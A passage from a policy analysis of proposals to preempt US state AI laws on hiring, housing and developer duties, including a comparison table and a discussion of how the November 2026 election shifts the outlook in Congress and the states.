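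The savings clauses matter most to the people these laws protect. Under them, Illinois could still forbid employers from using discriminatory AI, because employers are deployers. Massachusetts could bring another case like Earnest, because its consumer-protection statute applies to every business. New York City could still require bias audits, because the employer is responsible for the audit even when the vendor arranges it.

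Colorado's requirement that developers give customers information about their systems' training data and limitations is a harder case. A vendor could call it a transparency rule aimed at developers. Colorado would reply that the bill concerns catastrophic risks, which a tenant-screening score does not pose. Colorado has the better argument, given the bill's purpose, but Congress could settle the matter by adding a sentence that preserves all state rules on consequential decisions.

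In November, Trahan began to rework the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would preempt only state laws less stringent than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

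This would make the federal law a minimum that states could exceed, instead of a limit on how strict they can be. Suppose the federal law gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and a state gave them 24. If the law barred states from regulating incident reporting, only the 72-hour deadline would apply. With a federal minimum, the state could keep its 24-hour deadline, and only weaker state rules, such as a one-week deadline, would be overridden.

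### What would survive

None of these proposals would repeal a federal civil-rights or consumer-protection statute, so Title VII, the Fair Housing Act and the credit laws would apply as before. The proposals differ in which parts of state law they would leave in place.

| Proposal | General state civil-rights and consumer laws | State rules for companies that use AI to decide | State rules for AI developers |
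|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, 2025 | Survive if they treat AI like other tools | Unenforceable for ten years, with few exceptions | Unenforceable for ten years, with few exceptions |
| Executive Order 14365 | Survive | Survive, but states risk lawsuits and lost grants | Survive, with the same risks |
| White House framework, 2026 | Survive | At risk where they burden otherwise lawful conduct | Congress would bar rules on development |
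| FTC accuracy statement | Survive unless a court finds a conflict | Survive unless a court finds a conflict | Survive unless a court finds a conflict; the FTC names Colorado |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Survive | Survive | Unenforceable for three years, if they concern development |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Survive | Survive | No new duties in the three areas |
| FRONTIER Act as Trahan is reworking it | Survive | Survive | Only weaker state rules would give way |

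General laws would remain largely intact in nearly every row of the table, but Americans would lose a lot of protection if only those laws remained. A tenant can sue under a general civil-rights law only if she suspects discrimination, and the laws at risk are often the ones that would require her to be told that software scored her.

### One rule or many

The best argument for a national rule is that New York City, Colorado, California and Connecticut each define differently how much a tool must influence a decision before their duties apply. An employer that uses one tool for applicants in all four places needs four legal analyses before it knows whom to notify. A large employer can pay for them, but a small vendor may stop selling in some states or avoid useful features.

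Developers also complain that, because a company usually trains one model for the whole country, the strictest state can set the rules for people who never voted for its legislators. This argument is strong for rules on training and safety testing but much weaker for rules on hiring and housing, where the decision affects a person in a particular state and companies have complied with differing state discrimination laws for decades.

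One argument for letting states experiment is that legislators elsewhere can learn from a law's mistakes without imposing them on the whole country. New York City's law exposed the weaknesses of letting employers classify themselves and of measuring ratios at the median. Colorado found a general duty of care hard to defend and tried detailed standards for human review instead. A national statute with the same defects would have been much harder to repair, because Congress has not passed any version of Wyden's bill in seven years.

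Letting states experiment also has drawbacks. People in states without AI laws wait for protection, and legislators sometimes copy a bill without studying its results. Congress could reduce the compliance burden without cancelling state duties by adopting common definitions, so that the same tool is covered everywhere, and a standard notice that satisfies every state. It did something similar in credit reporting, where it set national rules on some matters, such as the deadline for investigating disputes, and left many others to the states.

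Preemption is hard to justify at present because there is no federal substitute for the state laws. Federal agencies have retreated from disparate-impact enforcement, and no federal statute would replace the notices and reviews that states now require. A moratorium would make the rules uniform for companies only by removing the state requirements.

### What the November 2026 election changes

Democrats won control of both chambers on 3 November. Lau and colleagues put the seat counts at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and Hakeem Jeffries is set to become Speaker. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer, who convened the AI working group, as their leader on 1 December, so he will again control the chamber's agenda.

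After January, a preemption bill written only by Republicans will have almost no chance of passing Congress. Republican leaders have a few weeks left to try to attach one to the defence bill, but they would need Democratic votes in the Senate, and Democrats have little reason to settle before they take over. Something like Trahan's floor is more likely to pass. Its Republican support is not assured, since Obernolte has not accepted it, and it would need at least four Republican votes to reach the 60 required to end debate in the Senate.

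Wyden, Markey and Clarke can expect hearings for their bills, which mostly sat in committee under Republican control. Enactment is less likely while Trump can veto them. If every member voted and every Democrat voted to override, Democrats would still need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. Few Republicans have sponsored such bills. In October, Jeffries had not ruled out a select committee on AI, but incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions.

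Congress can conduct oversight without the president's signature. From January, Democratic chairs can subpoena the FTC's records on the accuracy statement and ask how the Justice Department chooses which states to sue. The Senate can also refuse to confirm new FTC commissioners. None of this forces the FTC to withdraw its statement or resume the cases it dropped.

The results may matter more in the states. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. They also won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Texas is the most relevant, because only the attorney general can enforce that state's AI Act. Ken Paxton's Democratic successor could investigate hiring and lending software more actively, but would still have to prove intent under the act and would need to use other laws for a case about unequal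 effects.
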